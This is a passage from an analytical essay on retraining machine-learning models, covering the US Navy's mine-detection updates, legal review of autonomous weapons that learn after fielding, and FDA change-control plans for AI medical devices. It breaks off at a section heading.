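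The sources differ on which steps their figures cover. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that deploying a model used to take six months. Beck and Plumb use the same figure for a process that includes retraining and retesting. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by the contractor Domino, gives separate figures for retraining, which fell from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment, which fell from 6 months to 6 days. If one step follows the other, a whole update went from 18 months to 12 days. That is still a cut of about 98%, but the difference between 6 and 12 days matters when an enemy is laying new mines.

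It is also unclear whether the few days include collecting and labelling the new images. Labelling could easily take longer than training, especially if divers have to confirm what an object is. The exercise shows that a fast update is possible, but one case is not enough to establish how long updates typically take.

The figure measures time and doesn't show whether the new model finds more mines. Commander Shaun Lieb credited the project with improving the Navy's ability to detect targets, and Commander Eli Ford said that developers had trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment", according to Verdict (2024). Neither statement included a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

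Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy lead, told Bloomberg that the effort had helped to halve the time it takes to search the seabed for mines, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. A worse detector could also produce these savings, because a model that misses more mines sends sailors fewer images to review, and the mission ends sooner. To rule this out, the Navy would have to publish miss rates for the old and new versions on the same stretch of seabed.

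A fast update can leave too little time to gather enough test cases. Suppose the Navy has 20 independent sonar images of a new Iranian mine that it kept out of training, and the retrained model recognises all 20. At 95% confidence, the model could still miss up to about 14% of such mines. That may be good enough for deciding where to send divers first, but the model would be a poor basis for declaring a shipping lane clear.

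### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The Navy has since put much more money into the project. In April 2025, Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a $16.5 million award to Domino under a Pentagon scheme for buying new technology quickly. The work covered developing, deploying and retraining models for underwater vehicles, and was expanding beyond mines. During the US effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reported that the Navy had given Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, a year after the earlier award.

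Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said that if vehicles in the Baltic had models trained on Russian mines, the Navy could have them ready for Iranian mines in the strait in a week instead of a year. He was illustrating what the software might do, and his company sells it. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. The size of the contract shows that the Navy wants the capability, but it is weaker evidence that retrained models have found Iranian mines.

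The Navy is also buying more Lionfish underwater drones for mine detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*, but the order does not show that these drones run Project AMMO's models. In July 2026, the acting Navy secretary signed a data and AI strategy whose central measure is Mean Time to Effect, which Domino describes as the time it takes to turn raw sensor data into an operational result. Programme managers judged on this measure will have good reason to shorten every step in that process, including the checks.

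The vehicle only marks shapes for a sailor to inspect, but Campbell said in 2024 that the Navy was exploring the same technology to identify enemy ships and planes. A model that recognises ships can help to choose targets, and retraining it would then affect whom a weapon might hit.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The article does not prescribe a procedure for the review. Only a handful of states are known to carry out such reviews, and lawyers do not generally regard the duty as binding on states outside the treaty.

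The United States is not a party to the treaty but has reviewed weapons since before the treaty existed. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, describe the current rules. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The reviewing lawyer asks whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the lawyer considers how forces plan to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

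The legal review of a rifle or a shell depends mostly on the weapon's physical properties. Engineers can measure how a shell fragments, and every shell of the same design will fragment in roughly the same way. The soldier who fires it remains responsible for telling a tank from a school bus.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Its reviewers therefore have to examine questions that normally arise only when someone plans an attack, such as whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians. They also have to decide how accurate it must be. Some lawyers propose the accuracy of a trained human operator as a minimum, but the standard for humans is unsettled. Some armed forces require a "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful, which is hard to translate into an error rate for a neural network.

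Test evidence fully applies only to the version of a weapon that was tested, whatever standard the lawyers choose. This is true even if the retrained version looks the same and carries the same warhead.

### Reviewing a weapon that learns after fielding

The difficulty is greatest for online, or in situ, learning. A carefully worked-out legal argument about such weapons runs as follows:

1. A state must review a weapon before its forces use it, and the review must cover how the weapon will behave in the circumstances its forces expect.
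2. A weapon that learns in service can come to behave in ways that the reviewers never saw.
3. For all but the most tightly constrained weapons, reviewers probably cannot assess in advance everything the weapon might learn.
4. Reviews should therefore continue at intervals after fielding.
5. A review that looks only at what the weapon has already learned comes too late, because the weapon may have used that behaviour in combat.
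6. Each review must therefore also cover whatever the weapon might reasonably learn before the next one.

Periodic review in the field is therefore lawful only if the reviewers are confident enough that the weapon will not learn to do something unlawful between reviews. How tightly its learning is limited should depend on how serious the legal risk is.

If a weapon keeps learning after it is fielded, a single review beforehand has to show that everything it might do while in service will be lawful. The reviewers would have to predict what the weapon will encounter, how each encounter will change its parameters, and whether the resulting behaviour is lawful. There are far too many combinations to test, and a capable enemy will also try to create situations that nobody predicted.

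Periodic review makes the task easier because reviewers have to show only that L(t) stays inside C until the next review, and L(t) grows less in a week than in ten years. They can make it easier still by shortening the interval or restricting what the weapon is allowed to learn. A weapon that is allowed to adjust only its aim might need infrequent reviews, while one that is allowed to change how it recognizes tanks might need a review after every mission and might not pass.

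Step 4 also has a textual basis. States known to review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification might matter legally, and the International Committee of the Red Cross reads Article 36 the same way. These readings arose when people made the modifications, but it seems reasonable to extend them to changes made by a weapon's own software, since the danger to civilians is the same.

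The argument requires a new review when a change brings behaviour with new legal risks, but not when the weapon only gets better at pursuing a fixed goal. Suppose a weapon's task is to locate and shoot a certain kind of vehicle. If it learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, it does the same task better. If it learns that it hits more often by firing when the target is close to civilians, the goal is still the same, but the risk to civilians has grown and the weapon needs another review. The designer could avoid this by preventing the weapon from attacking any closer to civilians than the original review assumed.

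Such a limit works only as well as the weapon recognises civilians. A rule that blocks any shot within 200 metres of a civilian has no effect if the network has learned to classify that civilian as a soldier, so an attack can comply with the rule and still be unlawful. Designers can set hard limits on distance, speed or area fairly easily, but limiting recognition is much harder because a small change in the weights can move some objects from one class to another. The distinction between optimisation and new behaviour therefore seems clearer for aiming than for target recognition, where most of the legal risk lies.

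Periodic review is also difficult in practice, because reviewers with the right expertise must be nearby and have access to the weapons during combat. One review can cover every copy of a frozen model release, but if 500 weapons each learn from their own missions, there may soon be 500 different sets of parameters to review. Some researchers are working on weapons that would send an alert when they had learned something that called for a new review. This would require a reliable way to measure legally important change, and the size of the change in a model's weights is a poor measure of it.

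### Tampering, and how often to retrain

Some technical experts are stricter and would rule out online learning for a different reason, which is that an adversary could tamper with the training data. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research took this position in May 2023, in evidence that appears in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). When Lord Sarfraz asked how to prevent such tampering, van Diggelen answered that the development team should select the data and check that nobody had interfered with it, "so no online learning", meaning that a system should not train on whatever it encounters.

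In war, the enemy can control some of the data a system receives. If a recognition model updates itself using the vehicles its sensors detect, an enemy could drive decoys past it until it stops recognising real vehicles. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Southampton, gave the committee a more serious example, in which tampered training data lead a system to mistake a child with a toy gun for a terrorist.

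Retraining at base reduces this risk because people can inspect the data first, but some risk remains because images from the field may show the same decoys. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, warned the committee that developers find it increasingly hard to control all their data because they use off-the-shelf components and open sources from the web. If analysts discovered that a batch of images was false, the Navy's records of model lineage would let them find every release that used it.

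Van Diggelen also described how an enemy can change what things look like, for instance by camouflaging vehicles in an unusual way, so that a model trained on untampered data no longer recognises them. Retraining can reduce this danger. Long intervals between releases protect the training data but leave the model out of date for longer. Calder told the committee that she would expect developers to retrain such systems regularly, and called how often they should do so "a big question".

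The right interval between updates probably depends on the system. For a mine hunter, it might depend on how often the vehicles move to a different seabed and how quickly the enemy introduces new mines. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, it might depend on how quickly the enemy changes its camouflage and how much time analysts need to check the new images. Ramchurn said that personnel in Ukraine had built machine-learning and drone systems within two weeks and used them with some success. An annual release would be of little use against an opponent working at that speed.

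### Directive 3000.09 and the policy changes of 2026

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, requires a system to be tested and evaluated again after changes to its operating state, including changes due to machine learning, to confirm that it still operates as intended and has kept its safety features. The directive also restates the requirement that lawyers review both the acquisition and the modification of autonomous weapons, as the Lieber Institute post notes.

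A test can show that a retrained model wrongly marks 2% of farm vehicles as tanks. A lawyer judges whether a force may lawfully use a weapon with that error rate, and under what restrictions. A weapon that passes the test because it meets its specification may still need new restrictions, perhaps a ban on using it near farmland during harvest.

The retesting rule works well for numbered releases, because each one is a definite new version to test. It works poorly for online learning because, read literally, it would require a weapon that updates its parameters after every engagement to be retested each time. A developer might instead try to have the whole permitted range of changes tested in advance, but that brings back the problem of predicting what the weapon might learn.

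In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. The unpublished document envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also allows that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

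In June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The order also called for policy updates at the Pentagon. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the department's definitions, when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means.

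None of these developments shows that the Pentagon has revised Directive 3000.09. The targeting doctrine is a separate document, and the dispute about definitions does not settle what will happen to the retesting rule. The definitions still matter for retraining because a narrower one could take a weapon outside the directive. The retesting rule for autonomous weapons might then no longer apply to it, even if the rule's wording stayed the same.

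### When retraining needs a new review

McKee and Colclough's Lieber Institute post centres on a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon no longer recognises the tanks. Its developers can retrain the model on pictures of tanks with tyres, perhaps within hours. The weapon still attacks tanks with the same warhead, so it is unclear whether it needs another legal review.

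The present rules leave room for argument about whether a retrained weapon needs a new legal review. The Pentagon's general policy covers all modified weapons, but the Army's regulation is narrower. It calls for a new review if soldiers change a weapon in the field in a way that substantially alters its intended use or expected effects. A lawyer could argue that the retrained weapon has the same use, since it was always meant to destroy tanks. Another could reply that its effects include whatever it hits by mistake, which retraining may have changed.

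Both could be partly right, as an invented example shows. A test set contains 40 tanks covered in tyres and 500 farm trailers carrying old tyres.

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks marked as targets (of 40) | 8 | 36 |
| Trailers marked as targets (of 500) | 1 | 25 |
| Correct answers (of 540) | 507 | 511 |
| Trailers as a share of everything marked | 11% | 41% |

The retrained version finds far more tanks, and its overall accuracy rises slightly, from 93.9% to 94.6%. But it also marks 25 trailers as targets, while the old version marked one. The intended use has not changed under the Army's wording, but the test in the argument about in situ learning would require a new review because the risk to civilians has grown. That test seems better, since the main legal reason to review a target recogniser is to find out whom it might attack. It is also easier to apply, because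 the developer can count how many trailers the system marks as targets.

The test applies however the weapon acquired its new parameters, so freezing the model does not exempt the weapon. But freezing gives lawyers a fixed version to examine before anyone uses it, which they would not have if the weapon retrained itself overnight.

### Who should approve it

The Army's National Security Law Division currently reviews weapons on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior lawyer. If a modification is substantial enough to invalidate the original legal opinion, the division must review the weapon again, so a commander in theatre cannot approve such a change alone. The Judge Advocate General may assign particular systems to other offices, so the Army could delegate some reviews without changing the law of war.

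McKee and Colclough want the Army to delegate more of its weapons reviews. They point to Ukraine, where each side responds quickly to the other's innovations, and argue that one central office is a single point of failure and cannot keep up. They propose that unit lawyers conduct preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as a system matures, and that the Army delegate more during combat operations. They also suggest that a central office review the base system and lawyers in theatre review later modifications. Their last proposal would keep decisions central but create a faster board to make them, with software to help sort urgent cases.

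One reason to approve updates quickly is that an outdated model can endanger civilians as well as soldiers. Suppose civilians start fitting metal cages to their lorries to protect them from drones, and a weapon's old model classifies the cages as military equipment. Each day the corrected version awaits approval, the weapon may attack more lorries. A commander could withdraw it in the meantime, but that would leave the troops who depend on it less well protected.

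It is harder to judge how much time central review adds. McKee and Colclough do not say how long reviews take. In the Navy's case, the known causes of the six-month delay were hard drives, separate networks and maintenance schedules, and none of the officials mentioned lawyers. But review time matters more as the other steps get faster. A 30-day legal review would lengthen a 180-day update by a sixth, but would make a six-day update take six times as long.

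Central review also has advantages. An office that reviews modifications from every theatre can notice when two units have accepted very different risks to civilians. It can also check whether a model retrained for one region is about to be sent to another, where tyres on a trailer may be much more common. Its lawyers do not work for the commander who urgently needs the weapon back. A unit's own lawyer, however conscientious, may find it difficult to refuse an update when the unit is losing vehicles to tanks that its weapons fail to detect.

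The risk of tampering is another reason for caution. The newest field data are the most useful for retraining, but an enemy has had the best chance to influence them and analysts have had the least time to check them. A central team can compare them with older records and reports from elsewhere, but people in theatre may be the only ones who know, for example, that local farmers use tyres to hold down the covers on their haystacks.

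Although the Army lawyers argue for speed, each of their proposals keeps some role for a central office. The most promising is central review of a base system with local review of modifications. This resembles how a medical regulator approves certain changes to a device in advance. For it to work, the central office would have to specify which changes reviewers in a theatre may approve. "Retraining on new enemy tactics" is too broad a category because it would include both the lorry correction and the tyre update.

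It would be better to divide updates by their effect on what the weapon attacks. Lawyers in theatre could approve a retrained model if tests showed that it was no more likely than the reviewed version to mark any protected class of object as a target. A model that was more likely to do so would go to the central office. The lorry correction would probably pass, but the tyre update would not, at least until its developers had dealt with the trailers. Retraining often causes errors in cases that the old model got right, so the tests would have to cover all the protected classes, not only the one that prompted the update.

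Such a test needs many cases. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 1,500 trailers without an error to show at 95% confidence that a model marks no more than 0.2% of trailers as targets. A unit in the field cannot collect that many in a few days. The central office could build the collection in peacetime, keep it from the developers, and let units in a theatre test each new version on it within hours. The unit's lawyer would need to add local objects that the collection lacks, such as haystacks with tyres on top, and send the update to the central office if there were too few pictures of them to test the model.

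## Medical devices: locked models and changes approved in advance

US medical regulators already use something like the arrangement suggested for weapons, in which a central office reviews a base system and decides in advance which changes others may approve. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its FDA submission for a new device. The plan lists the updates the manufacturer intends to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without seeking approval again.

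### Why each update needed a new submission

Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the US market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk devices.

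On every route, the FDA judges each device on the evidence for that device. A manufacturer that changes a cleared device must file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The rule is stricter after premarket approval, when almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplementary application.

Regulators wrote these rules with changes of material, design and manufacturing process in mind. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA applied them to machine learning and expected many updates to involve retraining on new data or altering the model's architecture. Under the existing rules, such updates would need FDA review. No rule required manufacturers to lock their models, but a device that changed daily might have needed a new submission each day. When the FDA finished its first guidance on change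 plans in December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked.

The rules also treat retraining a model differently from leaving it alone. A manufacturer has to file when it retrains its model to find more tumours, but not when it leaves the model unchanged, even if the model now finds fewer tumours than it did when the FDA cleared it.

### What a locked model costs a hospital

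Hospital models are prone to drift because many of their inputs record what staff do as well as the patients' condition. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model that uses blood lactate to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the model learns to associate the order with sepsis. If the hospital then tells staff to order the test more often, the model's predictions get worse even though the disease and the patients haven't changed.

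A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order the test for 40 of them and for 60 of the others. A patient whose doctor orders the test then has a 40% chance of having sepsis. Under the new policy, staff test 48 of the septic patients and 552 of the rest, so the chance falls to 8%. A locked model continues to treat a test order as a strong warning. In this case monitoring software would detect the change quickly, because the number of tests would rise from 100 to 600.

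A failure of this kind led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off alerts from a sepsis model in April 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model, made by the electronic health records supplier Epic, was raising false alarms. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of a virus.

Freezing was only part of the problem in Michigan. Retraining the model would have required data from many COVID-19 patients whose outcomes were known, and nobody had that data in the first weeks of the pandemic. A model that updated itself in service would have lacked the same data. Switching off the alerts was probably the best choice available, and the hospital could do it quickly because doctors and nurses could still spot sepsis without them.

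Moving a model to a new hospital can hurt its performance as much as changes over time can. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, cites a widely used commercial sepsis model that performed worse when researchers tested it at new institutions. Only 5.5% of the review's core studies reported validation at outside or multiple sites, and 5.8% reported a randomised evaluation. With so little testing outside the place where a model was developed, hospitals probably miss many slower declines too.

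*Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* lists other causes of decline within a single hospital, including new equipment, revised clinical guidelines and changes in administration. It also reports a proposal to retrain or recalibrate models every year. Recalibrating means adjusting a model's scores to match how often the outcome now occurs, which takes less data than full retraining. A yearly schedule would suit gradual changes, but a new policy on lactate tests can take effect overnight. The manufacturer needs a way to send out a corrected model sooner, but under the ordinary rules it might first have to prepare a submission and wait for a decision.

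### From a discussion paper to guidance

The plan the FDA proposed in 2019 had two parts. The first described what the manufacturer expected the algorithm to become, which defined a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The second set out how the manufacturer would make the changes and control their risks. The agency had already tried reviewing planned modifications in advance for several genetic sequencing tests.

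The 2019 proposal allowed some ambitious changes. Software that identified early signs of a disease might later help diagnose it definitively, if the manufacturer and the FDA had agreed how to test the change. But software for managing scar healing could not use its plan to start diagnosing melanoma, because a mistake would be far more dangerous.

The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to put the whole scheme into effect. Congress granted them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer with an authorised plan no longer has to file for changes consistent with it, but the plan must keep the device within its intended use, which appears to rule out the step from early signs to definitive diagnosis. FDA slides describe the section as "self-executing", so manufacturers could submit plans while the agency was still writing its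 guidance.

A draft of the guidance followed in April 2023. According to National Law Review, the next two versions are dated 4 December 2024 and 18 August 2025. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that the December version differed little from the draft, except that its title now covered AI in general instead of machine learning alone. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2024) highlighted a new section on tracking versions of a plan.

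The August 2025 version is the current one. The summary in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts as the December text and applies them to all three routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission and example scenarios, both of which are in the December text. In a separate draft, the FDA proposes similar plans for medical devices generally.

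Guidance of this kind does not bind manufacturers, who may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

### The description of modifications

The plan opens with a list of the intended changes and the reason for each. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "Retrain on new recordings to reduce false alarms, with no more than a stated loss of sensitivity" could be acceptable, because a reviewer can tell what the test would have to show. "Improve the model as new data arrive" would be too vague.

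The agency names three types of change that may be suitable for approval in advance. A manufacturer can improve accuracy by retraining on the same kind of input from the same population. It can extend the inputs, for instance to images from another maker's scanner. It can also adapt the device to a group of patients within the original population for whom there was previously too little data.

For each change, the description states whether software or a person implements it, whether every device receives the same version, and how often the manufacturer expects to make updates. It also links the change to a particular test in the next part of the plan.

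### The modification protocol

The protocol describes the methods for making, testing and releasing each change. It is the longest part of the plan and follows much the same cycle as a careful developer's release process.

In the protocol, the manufacturer explains which patients' data it will collect, from how many sites, and how it will decide the correct answer for each case. If clinicians supply that answer, the manufacturer should also state how many take part, what they see and how they settle disagreements. The data should represent the people on whom hospitals will use the device, including by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease.

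The FDA wants test data kept away from the development team and generally drawn from sites that supplied no training data. A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as the way its technicians position patients for an X-ray, and these would raise its score in a test at the same hospital. A manufacturer that plans to reuse a test set should say how it will stop its developers from learning too much about the contents. The agency also asks about controls against maliciously adding or deleting data.

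**Retraining.** The protocol specifies which parts of the software may change and which must stay the same. It also specifies what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift. If the manufacturer plans to change the architecture, for example by adding layers to a neural network, it should justify that separately.

**Performance.** The manufacturer chooses the measures, statistical method and acceptance criteria before it has a new model to test. It also checks qualities of the device that the update was not supposed to affect. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is reasonable but needs scrutiny, because a team that wants to ship an update will look harder for a fault in the test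 after a failure than after a pass.

The new version has to be compared with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a plan lets sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device detects, fall by up to three percentage points. If each update were compared only with its predecessor, five updates could each lose two points and pass, taking a device from 90% to 80%. Comparing every version with the original stops the decline at the second update, when the total loss reaches four points.

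**Release.** The manufacturer explains how it will install updates, tell users and revise the instructions. The FDA asks how clinicians will see which version produced a result, whether users can decline an update, and what would cause the manufacturer to return devices to an earlier version. It also asks about patients whose old data the manufacturer could run through the new model. The new version might find a suspicious lesion in last year's scan, and it is better to decide before the update goes out whether to tell patients about such findings.

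After release, the manufacturer should monitor safety and accuracy, and have a way to detect when performance changes in a particular group of patients.

### The impact assessment

The last part of the plan weighs the benefits and risks. The manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each have only one of the changes. For each change, it explains how the tests in the protocol would reveal or reduce the harm. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens when all of them are in place.

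Changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose one update makes an alarm less sensitive to brief dips in blood oxygen, because most of these are false readings. Another lets the device use a cheaper sensor that averages its readings over a longer time, which makes serious dips look shorter and shallower. Each update might pass its own test, but with both in place, the alarm could stay silent during a real emergency.

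### What falls outside a plan

The FDA illustrates the limits with six hypothetical devices. Each has an authorised plan, but the manufacturer later wants to do something the plan does not cover.

| Hypothetical device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care | Fewer false alarms with little or no loss of sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
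| Skin lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for one group of patients at particular sites | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better results in a subgroup of children |
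| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system supplied with a drug | Faster detection without falling below set accuracy limits | Use on a new population, or with a different dose of the drug |

The ventilator case is the strictest. The manufacturer makes exactly the change it had planned, but it has to use a different standard for what counts as a correct answer, so it must file again. The authorisation was based on a particular test, and a manufacturer free to choose another standard after seeing its results could choose the one that made the new model look best.

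In the X-ray case, the manufacturer trains on the same images and reaches the same accuracy for collapsed lungs as for feeding tubes. It still needs a new submission because the risks may differ. Doctors may respond differently to each finding, and nobody has examined what happens when the software misses a collapsed lung.

Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. The FDA intends to focus its review on whatever has changed most, and it does not plan to re-examine updates the manufacturer has already made correctly under the old plan.

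### Working through one update

In the FDA's intensive care example, software reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but the reduction must be statistically significant, and sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

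The agency uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are invented. The margin is three percentage points, and the test set contains 1,000 episodes in which a patient actually became unstable. The original device detects 900 of them and the retrained version 890. Both detect the same 870, while 30 are detected only by the original and 20 only by the retrained version.

Sensitivity has fallen by one point. To pass, the manufacturer has to show that the true loss is unlikely to exceed three points. If only the old version caught b of the n episodes and only the new version caught c, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here that is √(50 − 0.1) / 1,000, or about 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 0.4, so even the largest loss in the interval is below the three-point limit. If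 false alarms have also fallen significantly, the update passes.

With only 100 episodes and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the interval would extend to a loss of 5.4 points, so the update would fail even though the measured loss was the same. A manufacturer with a small test set therefore has to collect more cases or produce a much better model.

A new version can pass and still be less safe for some patients. This one misses 30 episodes that the old version caught, and its total misses rise by ten. The FDA would have accepted that possibility when it authorised the margin, presumably because staff respond faster to an alarm that is usually right. Reviewers have to judge on clinical grounds whether more reliable alarms justify the extra missed episodes, and they have to do so before any retrained model exists.

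The manufacturer decides whether the update has passed. It records the results in its quality system, the set of procedures that a device company must maintain, and releases the new version with revised labelling. No FDA reviewer needs to see the results first. The agency would make this decision in an ordinary submission, but the plan leaves it to a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. The safeguards are a test fixed in advance, records that inspectors can examine, and the threat of legal action.

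This seems a fair exchange for a narrow change with a clear test, but a poor one for a vague plan, because the manufacturer would decide whatever the protocol left open. If the agency's objections to the plan cannot be resolved, the manufacturer may withdraw it, and the agency can still authorise the device for sale without it.

### Automatic updates and local versions

In the guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". It notes that such plans are more complex, suggests firm limits on how far automatic updates may go, and recommends that manufacturers discuss these plans with the agency before applying. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance updates its model automatically.

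"Continuous learning" in this sense covers two different designs. In one, software retrains the model each month, runs the agreed test on data not used in training, and installs the new version only if it passes. This is ordinary retraining with an automatic release check, and it fits a change plan well. In the other, the device adjusts its parameters after every patient. The guidance mentions devices that adapt continuously during use, but it is hard to see how such a device could compare each new state with the original on a separate test set before using it. The manufacturer would have to show that every state within the permitted boundaries was safe, the same difficulty lawyers face with a weapon that learns in service.

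The plan can also allow versions for a single hospital or patient. It should state which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should tell users about changes specific to their site. Local versions could help considerably with drift, since one hospital's policy on lactate tests doesn't apply at another.

A single hospital may have too few patients to test its own version of a model. In the alarm example, 1,000 episodes were enough to pass the test and 100 were too few, and one hospital may take years to record 1,000. If 200 hospitals each had their own version, they would also need 200 tests. A manufacturer could make testing easier by limiting what each site can change, perhaps to the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Local staff would then have one number to check, and the manufacturer could test a range of thresholds in advance.

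Congress also dealt with the risk that a long series of unreviewed updates could become the standard for other products. A competitor seeking clearance by comparison with a device that has a plan must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### How common the plans are

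Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026. Some of these devices have no change plan, so the total is only an upper limit on the number of listed devices that have one. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

The plans appear to have become an established part of the system. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) published a final order classifying a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images. The official name of this type ends "with predetermined change control plan".

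Buyers can sometimes find out what a plan allows. The FDA recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. But manufacturers may withhold trade secrets, and if a summary omits the acceptance criteria, a hospital cannot judge how much worse a future version could be.

### When a successful model spoils its own training data

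A change plan makes retraining easier, but retraining can do harm even when every record is correct. Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate, and staff treat those it flags. If the treatment works, many of them recover. Their records then show worrying signs but no harm, so the next version learns to associate those signs with low risk.

Let r be the share of patients with a certain pattern of signs who would deteriorate without the alert. Let a be the share of alerts on which staff act, and e the share of deteriorations that prompt treatment prevents. If staff do not select which alerts to act on by how ill the patients are, the share who deteriorate in the new data is

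r′ = r(1 − ae).

Among 1,000 such patients with r = 40%, 400 would deteriorate without the model. If staff act on every alert and treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations, only 100 would deteriorate, making r′ 10%. A version trained on the new data may rate the pattern as low-risk and stop flagging it. Staff would then receive no warning, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients would deteriorate. Retraining again would restore the alert, but only after those patients had been harmed.

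Cleaning the data does not help, because the records are accurate. The usual release test, which compares both versions on recent hospital data, may make matters worse. Suppose the old version flagged all 1,000 patients in the data and 900 did not deteriorate. Those 900 look like false alarms, but 300 of them stayed safe because of the alarm. The new version flags none of the 1,000 and looks much better, though it misses the 100 who deteriorated despite treatment. A reviewer who compared only the total number of correct answers would approve the new version, even though it is more dangerous.

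A locked model avoids this problem because it keeps flagging the same patients. But its apparent accuracy will still fall after it goes into use, which looks just like drift to anyone monitoring it. If the change plan makes falling accuracy the trigger for retraining, the retraining could damage a model that was working well.

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, estimated the size of the effect using records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated a hospital acting on a model's predictions, varied how often clinicians followed those predictions and how well the treatment worked, and then retrained the model on the altered records.

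The researchers held sensitivity at 90%, meaning a model flagged nine in ten patients who had the outcome, and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly did not flag. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, so it flagged many more patients who would have survived anyway. Using one model can also make another less accurate. The mortality model lost between 8% and 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it after a hospital had begun using a different model for kidney injury.

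These figures depend on the simulated treatments. Real hospitals seldom know how often staff act on an alert or how much good it does, and many alerts probably change care too little to distort the data much. The simulation shows that a helpful model can make its successor worse, but not how often this happens in practice. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals record how they use their models.

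### Ways to protect the labels

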